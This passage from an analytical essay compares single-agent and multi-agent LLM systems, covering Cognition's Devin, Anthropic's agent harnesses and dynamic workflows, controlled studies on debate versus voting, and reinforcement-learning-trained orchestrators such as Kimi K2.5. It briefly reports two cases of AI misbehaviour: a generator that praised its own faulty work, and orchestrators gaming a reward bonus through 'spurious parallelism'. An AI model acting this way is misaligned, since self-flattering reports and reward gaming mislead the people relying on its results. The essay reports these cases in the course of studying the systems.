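The writing agent then uses its fuller context to decide which of the reviewer's objections to accept. The two principles are compatible if agents need shared context for decisions that have to agree, while a reviewer benefits from starting without it. But if the reviewer and the writer are copies of one model, they will share blind spots from training, which a clean context does not remove. Yan thought modern training was good enough for this to matter little. He gave no figures for missed bugs or false alarms, so his claim is hard to check.

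A second pattern, which Cognition calls the "smart friend", lets a cheap, fast model consult a more capable one. It did not work well with SWE-1.5, Cognition's own small model, because that model was poor at recognising when it needed help and at asking useful questions. It worked better when both models were strong. Cognition says that combining Claude and GPT models brought real gains on the hardest problems, because some models are better at debugging and others at interpreting images or writing tests. The edit-apply case does not weaken this argument for composites, since no single company's model has to be best at everything.

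Devin can also manage other copies of itself, dividing a large project among them and combining their results. The copies presumably write code at the same time, so Cognition's single-writer rule applies within each piece more than to the whole project. Yan reported that managers gave overly detailed instructions and that agents wrongly assumed they shared information with each other. He blamed training that had never required models to cooperate this way, and expected future training to help.

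Yan dismissed unstructured swarms, in which agents negotiate without a manager, as "mostly a distraction". By then, other developers had used large numbers of agents to build a web browser and a C compiler. He replied that such projects have a simple test of success, whereas most software also depends on judgments of taste.

### Which hand-built parts disappeared

In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic experimented with simplifying a system that built whole applications from a short request. A *planner* turned the request into a detailed specification, a *generator* wrote the program, and an *evaluator* clicked through the running program and reported faults. In the first version, the generator worked in "sprints", adding one feature at a time. As Anthropic released better models, the engineer removed some of this structure and kept the rest.

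| Arrangement | Weakness it made up for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start with written handover notes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as its context filled | Dropped with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints of one feature each | The model lost its way on long tasks | Dropped with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after every sprint | The generator praised its own faulty work | Cut to one evaluation at the end with Opus 4.6 |
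| Planner | The generator attempted too little | Kept |

The engineer concluded that every such part reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably, but still useful for harder ones. A better model can therefore make an evaluator redundant on current tasks, while users move on to tasks that need one again. An earlier attempt to remove many parts at once had made the system worse, so some of the hand-built parts were improving its performance.

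The evidence that the extra agents helped comes mainly from one example. The engineer asked a single agent and the full system, both using Opus 4.5, for a program that makes simple video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the controls. The full system's program made games that worked, with some minor flaws, but it cost more than 20 times as much to produce. The person who built the system also judged the results.

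Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* generalizes from this experience and recommends removing what the model no longer needs and letting Claude coordinate its own actions. This advice is about hand-written coordination and does not imply using fewer agents. In Claude Code, the number of agents rose.

### Coding and research products by late 2026

According to Yan, Claude Code in June 2025 used subagents mostly to answer questions and never ran them alongside the main agent. By autumn 2026, it offered several ways to run many subagents at once. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* compares these methods.

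| | Subagents | Agent team | Dynamic workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the next step | Claude, turn by turn | A lead agent, turn by turn | A script that Claude has written |
| Where intermediate results go | Claude's context | A shared task list | The script's own storage |
| Usual size | A few tasks at a time | A handful of long-running agents | Dozens to hundreds of agents |

Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows as a preview on 28 May 2026, according to Huang. If a user asks Claude to convert 500 files from one programming language to another, for example, Claude writes a short program that lists the files, starts a subagent for each and has other subagents check the results. Each subagent can edit its own isolated copy, so no two change the same text. This partly addresses Yan's worry about conflicting decisions, but two subagents can still choose different styles.

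Research products kept their 2025 design and added more checking. The research workflow built into Anthropic's Claude Code sends agents to search from several angles, compares the sources, takes a vote on each claim and omits those that fail. In coding, Cognition's Devin combined a single writer with reviewers, advisers and managers. Free conversation between agents remained marginal in both companies' products. Agents in a Claude Code team can message each other directly, but Anthropic labels teams experimental, disables them by default and tells users to consider a lighter option first.

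Two companies are a small sample, and both earn money when customers run more agents. Anthropic's guide to dynamic workflows states that these workflows use more tokens and take longer, but gives no measurements of how much better the results are.

The scripts also complicate any claim that better models unify the systems around them. A model now decides how the agents divide each task, which a person used to do. But the script it writes is still a pipeline in the old sense, built in minutes by a general-purpose model that might have been expected to replace such pipelines. The script has fixed steps and can require each subagent to return its answer in a set format. Users can save it and run it again on new material.

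## What controlled comparisons of single and multiple agents found

Anthropic's 90.2% figure does not show whether its group of agents did better because it divided the work or because it used more computation. One way to separate the two explanations is to give a single model extra computation without any coordination, for example by *majority voting*, the method behind Gemini Ultra's MMLU result.

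Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates the problem with an experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) on 14 combinations of model and test.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |
| Vote over five separate answers | 74.7% |

The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but about three points lower than the vote. The vote counted the five answers the debaters gave before reading each other's, so the researchers could have scored higher with less computation by voting at that stage and skipping the rest of the debate.

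Voting saves more tokens than it seems to, because debaters also have to read each other's answers. Suppose five agents each answer once, read the other four answers, and answer again. They write ten answers and read 5 × 4 = 20. If the question and answer each make up half the tokens in one attempt, the debate uses as many tokens as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 separate attempts, four times as many as a vote over five attempts.

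Sajjadi Mohammadabadi draws a rule from this that helps interpret every other result. If a single-agent method scores at least as high as the group while using no more resources, coordination had no advantage on that test. To show an advantage, the group has to outscore a single-agent method that uses at least as many resources as it does.

### Why debate can lower accuracy

Agents in a debate can talk each other out of right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability 0.3, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability 0.1. If 60% of agents start out right, the share of right agents changes by 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06 in the first round. If 80% start out right, it changes by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02. At these fixed rates, debate raises accuracy only when the share that starts out right is below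 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, and lowers it when the share is above that. A stronger model, however, would probably also be harder to talk out of a right answer.

Debate also makes voting less useful, because agents that copy each other make the same mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After debating, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

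The debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 attempts scored 58.1% with 13,982. The difference in scores is within the margin of error. In a control condition, the program replaced each message with one about a different question, and the debaters still scored 55.0%. The content of the messages therefore made little difference to this model's score.

Those agents all had the same question and evidence. In another test, called Hidden Profile, five agents had different sets of clues. Each received four clues that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the clues chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five agents, after debating, chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all its private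 clues.

This is an extreme case of information lost at an interface, and the loss may be larger than usual because the model was a small one from 2024. Communication still helped, since the debaters did better than agents that saw the same partial clues and only voted, but it was a poor substitute for giving one agent all the clues.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Builders mostly use agents for longer work with tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group on such work. In an *independent* group, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* group has an orchestrator, while agents in a *decentralised* group debate. A *hybrid* group has an orchestrator, but its subagents also exchange some messages directly. The paper's current version covers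 260 combinations of design, task and model, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | One agent | Best group | Change, best group | Change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
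| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Typed commands on a computer | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in real programs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

On average, the groups did about as well as the single agent (−0.3%), but individual results included very large gains and losses. In financial analysis, one subagent could read a company's filings while others looked into the news and the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found. A single agent searched these one after another and covered less.

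To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent was needed, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could see the inventory. Some of this loss comes from dividing a job that was too small. A product could avoid it by letting the orchestrator do small jobs alone, which is roughly the effect of Anthropic's rules about effort.

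How closely the budgets were matched is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Kim and colleagues limited the total number of steps, so each agent in a group had fewer than the single agent. They also say that every system had the same total number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. Yet in their results the single agent and a centralised group succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), while the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the group must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps they matched the tokens used for reasoning but not those used for messages between agents.

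If the groups did use more tokens, their losses are more convincing, because they lost despite that advantage. Their gain in financial analysis is less certain, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed some of the large gap between 35% and 63%.

### The 17.2-fold figure

In this research, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often. The best-known number from the research is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* reported it as a comparison with the single-agent baseline, which a reader could easily take to mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. That is impossible here, because 17 times 53.4% is over 900%.

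The current version keeps the figure but gives it a narrower meaning. Kim and colleagues now distinguish the failure rate, which rises by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, from a "trace-level" measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' records. The 17.2 is a trace-level figure, and the corresponding figure for centralised groups is 4.4. The trace-level measure had no significant effect of its own on group performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the group.

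### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They derive this from a statistical model in which, leaving out some smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where *P* is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040 ÷ 0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to about 45%.

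The break-even threshold is imprecise because the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. With the second number held fixed, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The researchers call this saturation their most robust finding, but the evidence for it weakened under their statistical corrections. The drop in extra agents' usefulness as the single agent's score rises was significant before correction (p = 0.004), only suggestive after a correction for testing many terms at once, and not significant after a correction for having just six sets of tasks. The coefficient for the single agent's score alone remained significant, but it is positive and shows only that groups tend to do well where single agents do well.

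The rule worked for the two sets of tasks added in the latest version, where it matched the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, although each combination had only 20 test items. It failed elsewhere, including on financial analysis, where OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, already above the threshold, but 79% in a centralised group. Whether a task can be divided seems to matter more than how well one agent already does it.

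### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela controlled budgets more tightly by fixing the number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. Each question required several linked facts, such as a film's director and that person's birthplace. In the main comparison, a planner divided the question into steps, a series of agents shared the budget and passed their results along, and another agent wrote the answer. The single agent had the whole budget. Tran and Kiela also tested debate and three other designs.

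The paper's averages combine two kinds of model that had different results. The table shows each kind separately, and each figure is a simple average over two models and two sets of questions.

| Budget and models | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, open models | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 | 32% | 45% | 46% |
| 500 tokens, open models | 33% | 29% | 29% |
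| 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 | 45% | 46% | 47% |

The groups' apparent easy win with Gemini at 100 tokens is weak evidence, because 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning and Tran and Kiela found that Google's interface did not hold the budgets equal. A single Gemini call tended to use far fewer thinking tokens than it was allowed, while several calls together produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit. With the open models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, the single agent led by three or four points at 500 tokens. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, and it used fewer thinking tokens than any group.

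The argument behind the experiment rests on the data processing inequality, which implies that the messages *M* can never be more informative than the full context *C*. But a model may use a long input badly, so Tran and Kiela distinguish *C* from the degraded version that the model effectively uses. The messages can be more informative than this degraded version.

Suppose a report depends on ten facts in a long file, and a single agent has a 10% chance of missing each one. It finds all ten 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If ten subagents instead read one short section each, and each finds its fact 98% of the time and includes it in its summary 97% of the time, all ten facts reach the orchestrator (0.98 × 0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. The summaries lose less information than the single agent does by reading too much at once. Yan gave a similar reason for starting Cognition's reviewer with an empty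 context.

The argument also requires that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. Subagents that search the web bring in new evidence, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The comparison then depends on whether one agent with the same budget would have found that evidence itself.

### Nine studies together

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected nine studies, including those by Choi, by Kim and by Tran and Kiela, to see how general these results are. The studies covered 516 multi-agent configurations. On average, the groups were 4.2 points less accurate than a single agent that could vote among its own answers or had a matched budget, and they were no more accurate in 74% of the comparisons. Of 123 groups that had beaten a single answer, 53 lost their lead when the single model could vote, though most of those leads had been small enough to be due to chance.

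The average of −4.2 points combines two kinds of comparison. Groups of agents trailed voting by 5.1 points and a single agent with a matched budget by 1.2 points. Only two of the nine studies, Kim's and Tran and Kiela's, made the second comparison. Excluding Tran and Kiela's sequential design, which could count as one agent thinking in stages, moves their study's average from slightly negative to slightly positive. Groups lost most clearly to voting, and performed about as well on average as a single agent with an equal budget.

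Voting works only when a program can compare the answers, such as letters or numbers, so it can't choose between five different 20-page reports. For open-ended work, the nearest equivalent is a model that reads several attempts and picks one or combines them, which already involves some communication.

The collection may also be biased against groups. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The groups were on average 3.2 points worse than a single quick answer, so many of them were poor systems at any budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says the average describes these nine studies and does not estimate how often coordination helps in general. The range his statistical model predicts for a new study includes a gain.

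### Gains that survive, and what they cost

Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, deliberately left token budgets unequal and measured how many extra tokens each improvement required. They tested five open models on programming contests, chess puzzles and school mathematics competitions. They compared a single model's plain answer with three designs: criticising and revising its own answer, choosing among three attempts, and a debate between two agents with a judge. The largest average gain on any of the three subjects was 4.6 points, and the designs used roughly two to four times as many tokens as a plain answer.

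The benefit of using multiple agents did not increase on harder problems, which counts against the common advice to save groups of agents for difficult work. However, the problems were all short and self-contained, so "harder" meant harder for people to solve, not longer or made up of more parts. The value of each design varied greatly between models.

Developers usually give complicated systems more attention, which can confound a comparison even when budgets are equal. Leins and colleagues therefore used a program to improve the instructions for every method within the same limits. For a single model on programming problems, better instructions raised accuracy on the development set from 20% to 82%, far more than any design gained from extra calls. Comparing a carefully tuned group with a single agent that has a hasty prompt could therefore be badly misleading. The program tuned its instructions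 with only one of the five models, which may explain part of the variation between models.

Some published results favour groups of agents, but few come from a fair comparison with a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined one case in which a group scored 96.5% against 57.0%, but the two sides did not have matching tools. The only study in his collection with a positive average, by Wunderlich and colleagues, reported a two-point gain from two configurations, which he read off graphs of accuracy against cost. Ke and colleagues' system beat its developers' own baselines by 8.9 points but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. Developers who try many arrangements and report the best one can also mistake luck for a real advantage. In a simulation of 20 arrangements with no real advantage, failing to account for the search produced a false success about a quarter of the time.

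Weak models can sometimes contribute to a strong team. On the website task, Kim and colleagues compared debates between strong and weak models from the same company with debates among strong models only. The mixed teams scored 53% against 50% with OpenAI models, 47% against 37% with Anthropic models, and 42% against 43% with Google models. If this held generally, builders could replace some expensive agents with cheaper ones. However, the comparison was between teams, so it doesn't show how a mixed team would perform against one strong agent. In a wider trial of 13 mixtures, teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 points worse than teams of strong models alone, while debating teams did two points better, mostly because of their stronger members.

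### What builders can take from the tests

Under a matched token budget, an hour of work by one agent counts the same as six minutes by ten agents, but customers may prefer the faster result. If reading a source takes a minute, one agent needs 20 minutes for 20 sources, while five subagents need four, plus the time to plan and combine their work. Many people would pay for more tokens to save a quarter of an hour, and Anthropic reports large time savings for its Research feature. A company could reasonably choose multiple agents even if they only tied with a single agent in a compute-matched test.

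Multiple agents are faster than one only if they can work at the same time. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a simulated Mars rover for which either one agent or separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and planning made the decisions. The single agent answered much faster and used far fewer tokens, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The specialized agents were all describing the same situation, which fit easily in a single context.

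The tests also use much less text than the products. Kim's trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, while the context of Anthropic's orchestrator can reach 200,000. Tran and Kiela's exception, in which a single agent uses an overlong context poorly, is far more likely at 200,000 tokens than at 4,800. Most of the controlled evidence therefore comes from conditions that favour a single agent, and it may not apply to research that lasts for hours.

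The evidence on coding is closer to real-world use and mostly supports Cognition's caution. In Kim's test of program repair, the best group of agents did slightly worse than a single agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Neither result is evidence against using a reviewer that checks finished code.

### Whether stronger models lose more from working in groups

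If the unification claim is right, groups should fall further behind a single agent as models improve. Kim and colleagues come close to asserting this in the title of their journal version, which says that capable models can "outgrow the benefits of collaboration". Besides their threshold, they found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debates among copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, agents working in sequence at 500 tokens scored about two points lower than a single agent with Qwen3, and about four points lower with the higher-scoring DeepSeek model.

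Other results point the opposite way. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's collection, groups of reasoning models trailed single agents by 2.8 points and groups of ordinary models trailed by 5.3, although reasoning models are usually more capable. *The Collaboration Gap (2025)* reports that models that do well alone, including small models trained to imitate larger ones, often do worse when they have to collaborate. Weak models may therefore have the most to gain from a group but be the least able to work in one. Xin Liu, one of Kim's co-authors, told VentureBeat that groups remain valuable on tasks that divide naturally "regardless of model capability".

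A shrinking gain on a fixed test would be weak evidence anyway, because a model that scores 90% alone can gain at most ten points from a group. Groups could still be useful for harder work, which users tend to give better models. A proper test would compare several generations of models, choose tasks for each on which one agent scores about 50%, and match the budgets. None of these experiments did that, so the pattern is plausible but not established.

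Builders may drop extra agents even if the gap never grows, because on short, self-contained questions a group often costs several times as much as one agent and is no more accurate. They have less reason to do so when the work divides cleanly, doesn't fit in one context, or has to be finished quickly. Anthropic and Cognition now sell groups of agents for those jobs.

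## Training several agents as one system

The groups in those comparisons consisted mostly of general-purpose models that had not been trained to work together, and their builders coordinated them through written instructions. A builder can also keep several agents at run time but train them towards a common result, much as Waymo trains its three driving networks together. The choice between one agent and several leaves out this third option, which at least one company had partly adopted by early 2026.

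### Learning from a shared score

When the parts of a system exchange words, the gradient of a final loss cannot pass from one part to another. *Reinforcement learning* gets round this. A model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In simplified form, the change to the model's weights after attempt *y* is proportional to

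(r − r̄) × ∇ log π(y),

where *r* is the score, r̄ is the average score over the attempts, π(y) is the probability the model gave to what it wrote, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. The formula needs no gradient from any other agent. If an orchestrator writes an instruction, a subagent acts on it and the final answer scores well, the orchestrator becomes more likely to write such instructions.

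But one score for the whole group does not show which agent earned it. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. Suppose a searcher finds sources and a writer turns them into an answer. Each does good work half the time, independently, and the answer is right only if both do. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The table compares two ways of giving credit in the four equally likely cases. Shared credit gives both agents the score minus this average. Counterfactual credit gives each agent the score minus the average the group would get if the other agent's work stayed the same and this agent's varied as usual.

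| Searcher | Writer | Score | Shared credit, each agent | Counterfactual credit, searcher | Counterfactual credit, writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| good | bad | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| bad | good | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| bad | bad | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, shared credit penalises the searcher for the writer's mistake. Averaged over many runs, both methods give good work 0.5 more credit than bad work, so agents trained with shared credit do eventually learn to do good work. They need more runs because shared credit varies more from run to run. Counterfactual credit requires an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

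One agent's effect on a shared score is harder to detect in a larger group. Suppose 100 subagents each look for one fact and find it half the time, and the score is the number of facts found. One subagent's success adds one point, while chance variation among the other 99 typically moves the total by about five (√(99 × 0.25) ≈ 5). Detecting that one point at two standard errors takes roughly 400 runs, compared with about four in a group of two.

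Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, makes a similar informal argument about long runs. If every decision gets an equal share of one final score, the effect of any single decision becomes harder to detect as the run gets longer. This also applies to a single agent that makes hundreds of decisions. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator must also decide whether to start a subagent. A run with a subagent doesn't show how the same run would have gone without it, so the training program can't determine whether the subagent helped unless the orchestrator has tried both options in the same situation.

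### Research agents without subagents

The simplest way to train for a whole task is to use one agent instead of several. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks to train the agent behind deep research, a product it released in February 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi-Researcher in a similar way that year. In both cases one model learned to search, read and decide what to look for next, with no orchestrator to instruct it and no subagents to summarize for it.

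These agents come close to what the argument from history predicts, since one network learns the whole job from a measure of the final result. But Moonshot's next major design for research tasks used many agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on that design, explains that an agent working one step at a time takes longer with every step, and on a large task it can exhaust its context or its allowance of tool calls.

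### Kimi K2.5's trained orchestrator

Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model with an "Agent Swarm" mode. In this mode, an orchestrator can search, browse and run code itself. It also has one tool for creating a subagent with a name and a written role, and another for giving that subagent a task. Subagents work at the same time in separate contexts, and each sends back a single message when it finishes. According to Kimi's launch announcement, the orchestrator can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

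Anthropic's orchestrator also starts subagents and writes their tasks, following written advice about when to do so. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach its orchestrator whether to divide a task, when, and into what. The reward was

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish rewards it when they complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these two bonuses, and Moonshot reduced both weights to zero during training. The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the task.

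Moonshot added the first bonus because of what it calls *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator stops using subagents and does everything itself. The second prevents *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents to collect the first bonus without dividing the task usefully. As an invented example of how the terms interact, suppose an orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone but only 30% of the time when it delegates, because it has not yet learned to write good instructions. Let λ₁ be 0.1 and λ₂ be 0.3, and let r_parallel be 1 whenever it starts subagents. Its real subtasks finish 90% of the time, and its pointless ones finish 10% of the time.

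| What the orchestrator does early in training | r_perf only | With the parallel bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Works alone and starts pointless subagents | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Delegates the task | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Delegation earns the highest reward only with both bonuses. If practice then raises delegation's success rate to 70%, the orchestrator will keep delegating after the bonuses end, because 0.70 is more than the 0.50 it would get without delegating. Phasing out the bonuses also matters because an orchestrator could presumably earn both by assigning trivial subtasks that always finish.

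Moonshot made working alone less attractive in another way too. It limited *critical steps*, which measure how long a run takes and ignore how much work it involves:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in all. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Starting another subagent on a short job does not change the count. The training tasks also favoured dividing the work, because Moonshot wrote many of them to be hard for one agent to finish within its limits, though it did not tell the model to use subagents.

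These choices make it harder to infer what training would produce without the builders' steering. Serial collapse suggests that rewarding only results can push a system towards a single agent, at least while it is bad at delegating. The limit on critical steps pushes it towards several agents, because extra work done in parallel doesn't count towards the limit. If Moonshot had limited total steps, each subagent's work would have counted as much as the orchestrator's own, and training might have settled on one agent more often. Whether training produces one agent or many therefore depends partly on whether the builder wants to save time or computation.

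### Whether the subagents learned too

During K2.5's training, Moonshot adjusted only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen versions of models saved at an earlier point, and the orchestrator treated their replies as it would treat the results of a web search. The training was staged in that Moonshot phased out the bonuses over time and began with small subagents before moving to larger ones.

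*Kimi K2.5* gives credit assignment and unstable training as its reasons for freezing the subagents. Whether the final answer is right does not show which subagents did their jobs well. With the subagents frozen, any improvement must come from the orchestrator, so there is no need to divide credit between the two levels. It can still be unclear which of the orchestrator's decisions helped.

The orchestrator learned to work with its subagents, including their weaknesses, but no subagent learned to write the kind of report this orchestrator needs. Engineers get the same partial benefit when they train a parser on a speech recogniser's actual transcripts without changing the recogniser.

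K2.5 is harder to classify by the other meanings of unification. The orchestrator and subagents communicate in ordinary text, but training influences what the orchestrator writes, so the interface is partly learned. In use, the subagents also run on K2.5, so they may well share one network with the orchestrator. If they do, training the orchestrator also changed the subagents' weights, even though this training never scored the subagents' decisions.

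### What the swarm gained

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on BrowseComp, an in-house test, and WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from different sources.

| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its context when full | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The swarm beat the single agent in the first column by almost 18 points on BrowseComp, mostly because Moonshot counted an attempt as a failure if that agent's record outgrew its context window. An agent that instead discarded its history and continued came within 3.5 points of the swarm, though each BrowseComp score comes from only one run. The same rule applied to the single agent on WideSearch, but the second column has no WideSearch score to show how much the rule mattered. Moonshot designed its own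 test around jobs that suit a swarm, such as reading more than 100 documents.

The time savings are more impressive. On WideSearch the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent, and its advantage grew as the required score rose. But in these comparisons the swarm could do more total work than the single agent. On BrowseComp, for example, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100.

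None of these figures isolates the effect of training the orchestrator. Isolating it would require comparing the trained swarm with the same model dividing tasks by written instructions alone. Moonshot does report that accuracy and the use of parallel agents both rose during training, as they would if the training worked. In one of its showcase examples, K2.5 analysed 24 hours of video from a computer game by starting 32 subagents, one for each file. This example is less helpful as evidence because K2.5's published reasoning mentions a file of instructions telling it to use subagents for large videos.

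### Agents that bid for turns

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, went further than Moonshot by training every agent in the group, without an orchestrator. In their largest set of experiments, three agents had to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. A Logger specialised in wood, a Miner in stone and ore, and a Smith in crafting. Each agent had its own weights. At every turn, each agent bid a number between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acted.

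The bids also divide the credit. An agent that wins a turn with bid *b* passes a share *b* of the value it receives back to the agent that acted before it, and keeps the rest:

- value at turn *t*: vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁ × vₜ₊₁
- credit kept: (1 − bₜ) × vₜ

Suppose the Logger, Miner and Smith act once each, in that order, with bids of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the Smith's move earns a reward of 10. The Smith keeps 2 and passes back 8. The Miner keeps 4 and passes back 4. The Logger keeps 2, and the last 2 go to nobody because no one acted before it. Each agent then learns from the credit for its own turns, so the Logger can learn from a reward that arrived after it had finished.

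The agents also had to learn when to bid. The training program went back to a turn that two agents had bid for, let the runner-up act instead, and played the episode to its end. It then trained the original winner to prefer whichever bid had led to the higher total reward. The replay supplies the missing half of the comparison that Zhang describes, but it requires playing many episodes twice.

Xu and colleagues compared the group of agents with a single model trained by reinforcement learning, counting replays and bids toward the group's training budget. On tasks held back from training, the group did about twice as well as the single model.

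| Task | One model | Three trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft (reward) | 20.3 ± 4.1 | 41.5 ± 5.9 |
| Robot navigation (reward) | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 1.23 ± 0.18 |
| Research questions (correct) | 9.0% ± 2.1 | 21.0% ± 4.1 |

The researchers matched training computation, but the group had three sets of weights and the single model had one, which could explain some of the gain. Another experiment suggests that coordination also mattered. Three agents that took turns in a fixed order during training reached a reward of about 15 in Minecraft, below the single model. With bidding but random credit they reached 31, and with the full method about 42. However, the fixed order is a weak baseline because it makes the Smith act even when the group needs wood.

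Training also changed how the agents divided the work. Before reinforcement learning, the Logger took about 80% of the turns late in an episode. Afterwards, it took 45% and the Miner took 40%. The designers had chosen the three roles in advance, and the group learned when to use each one. The models were small. Only one agent acted at a time, so the method offers none of the swarm's speed.

This is the clearest example of the third outcome. All the agents learn from a shared reward, and they stay separate because the training makes their separation useful. However, this is a laboratory result with three agents, which is far from a product with 100.

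### Whether models orchestrate well

If training for orchestration gives a general skill, K2.5 should also direct unfamiliar subagents well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. The orchestrators could not use tools or solve problems themselves, so they had to delegate to subagents from a pool of six small models, each made by a different company and none by Moonshot.

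GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Kimi K2.5 came ninth with 32.8. It ran more subagents at once than any other model but did not save the most time. On the problems based on WideSearch, the kind of work Moonshot had trained it for, K2.5 scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. K2.5 came second on two tasks that depended on giving the right job to the right subagent.

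One explanation is that K2.5 learned to direct its own subagents and the skill did not carry over to others, a drawback one would expect from fitting parts to each other. But the test differed from Moonshot's in several ways, including its ban on tools, and GPT-5.4 may simply be a stronger model. The results do suggest that starting many subagents is not the same as coordinating them well. Gao and colleagues found that, across all ten models, combining the subagents' results was the weakest skill, behind dividing the task and assigning the pieces.

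Other companies' training is harder to assess. Zhang found that public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe how their agents run in parallel but do not disclose whether the companies train that coordination. Academic experiments provide only some of the missing evidence, since most involve runs of 10 to 100 steps. Training on long runs can require many more tool calls. If each problem needs eight attempts of 1,500 calls each, one problem takes 12,000 calls.

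### When different companies own the agents

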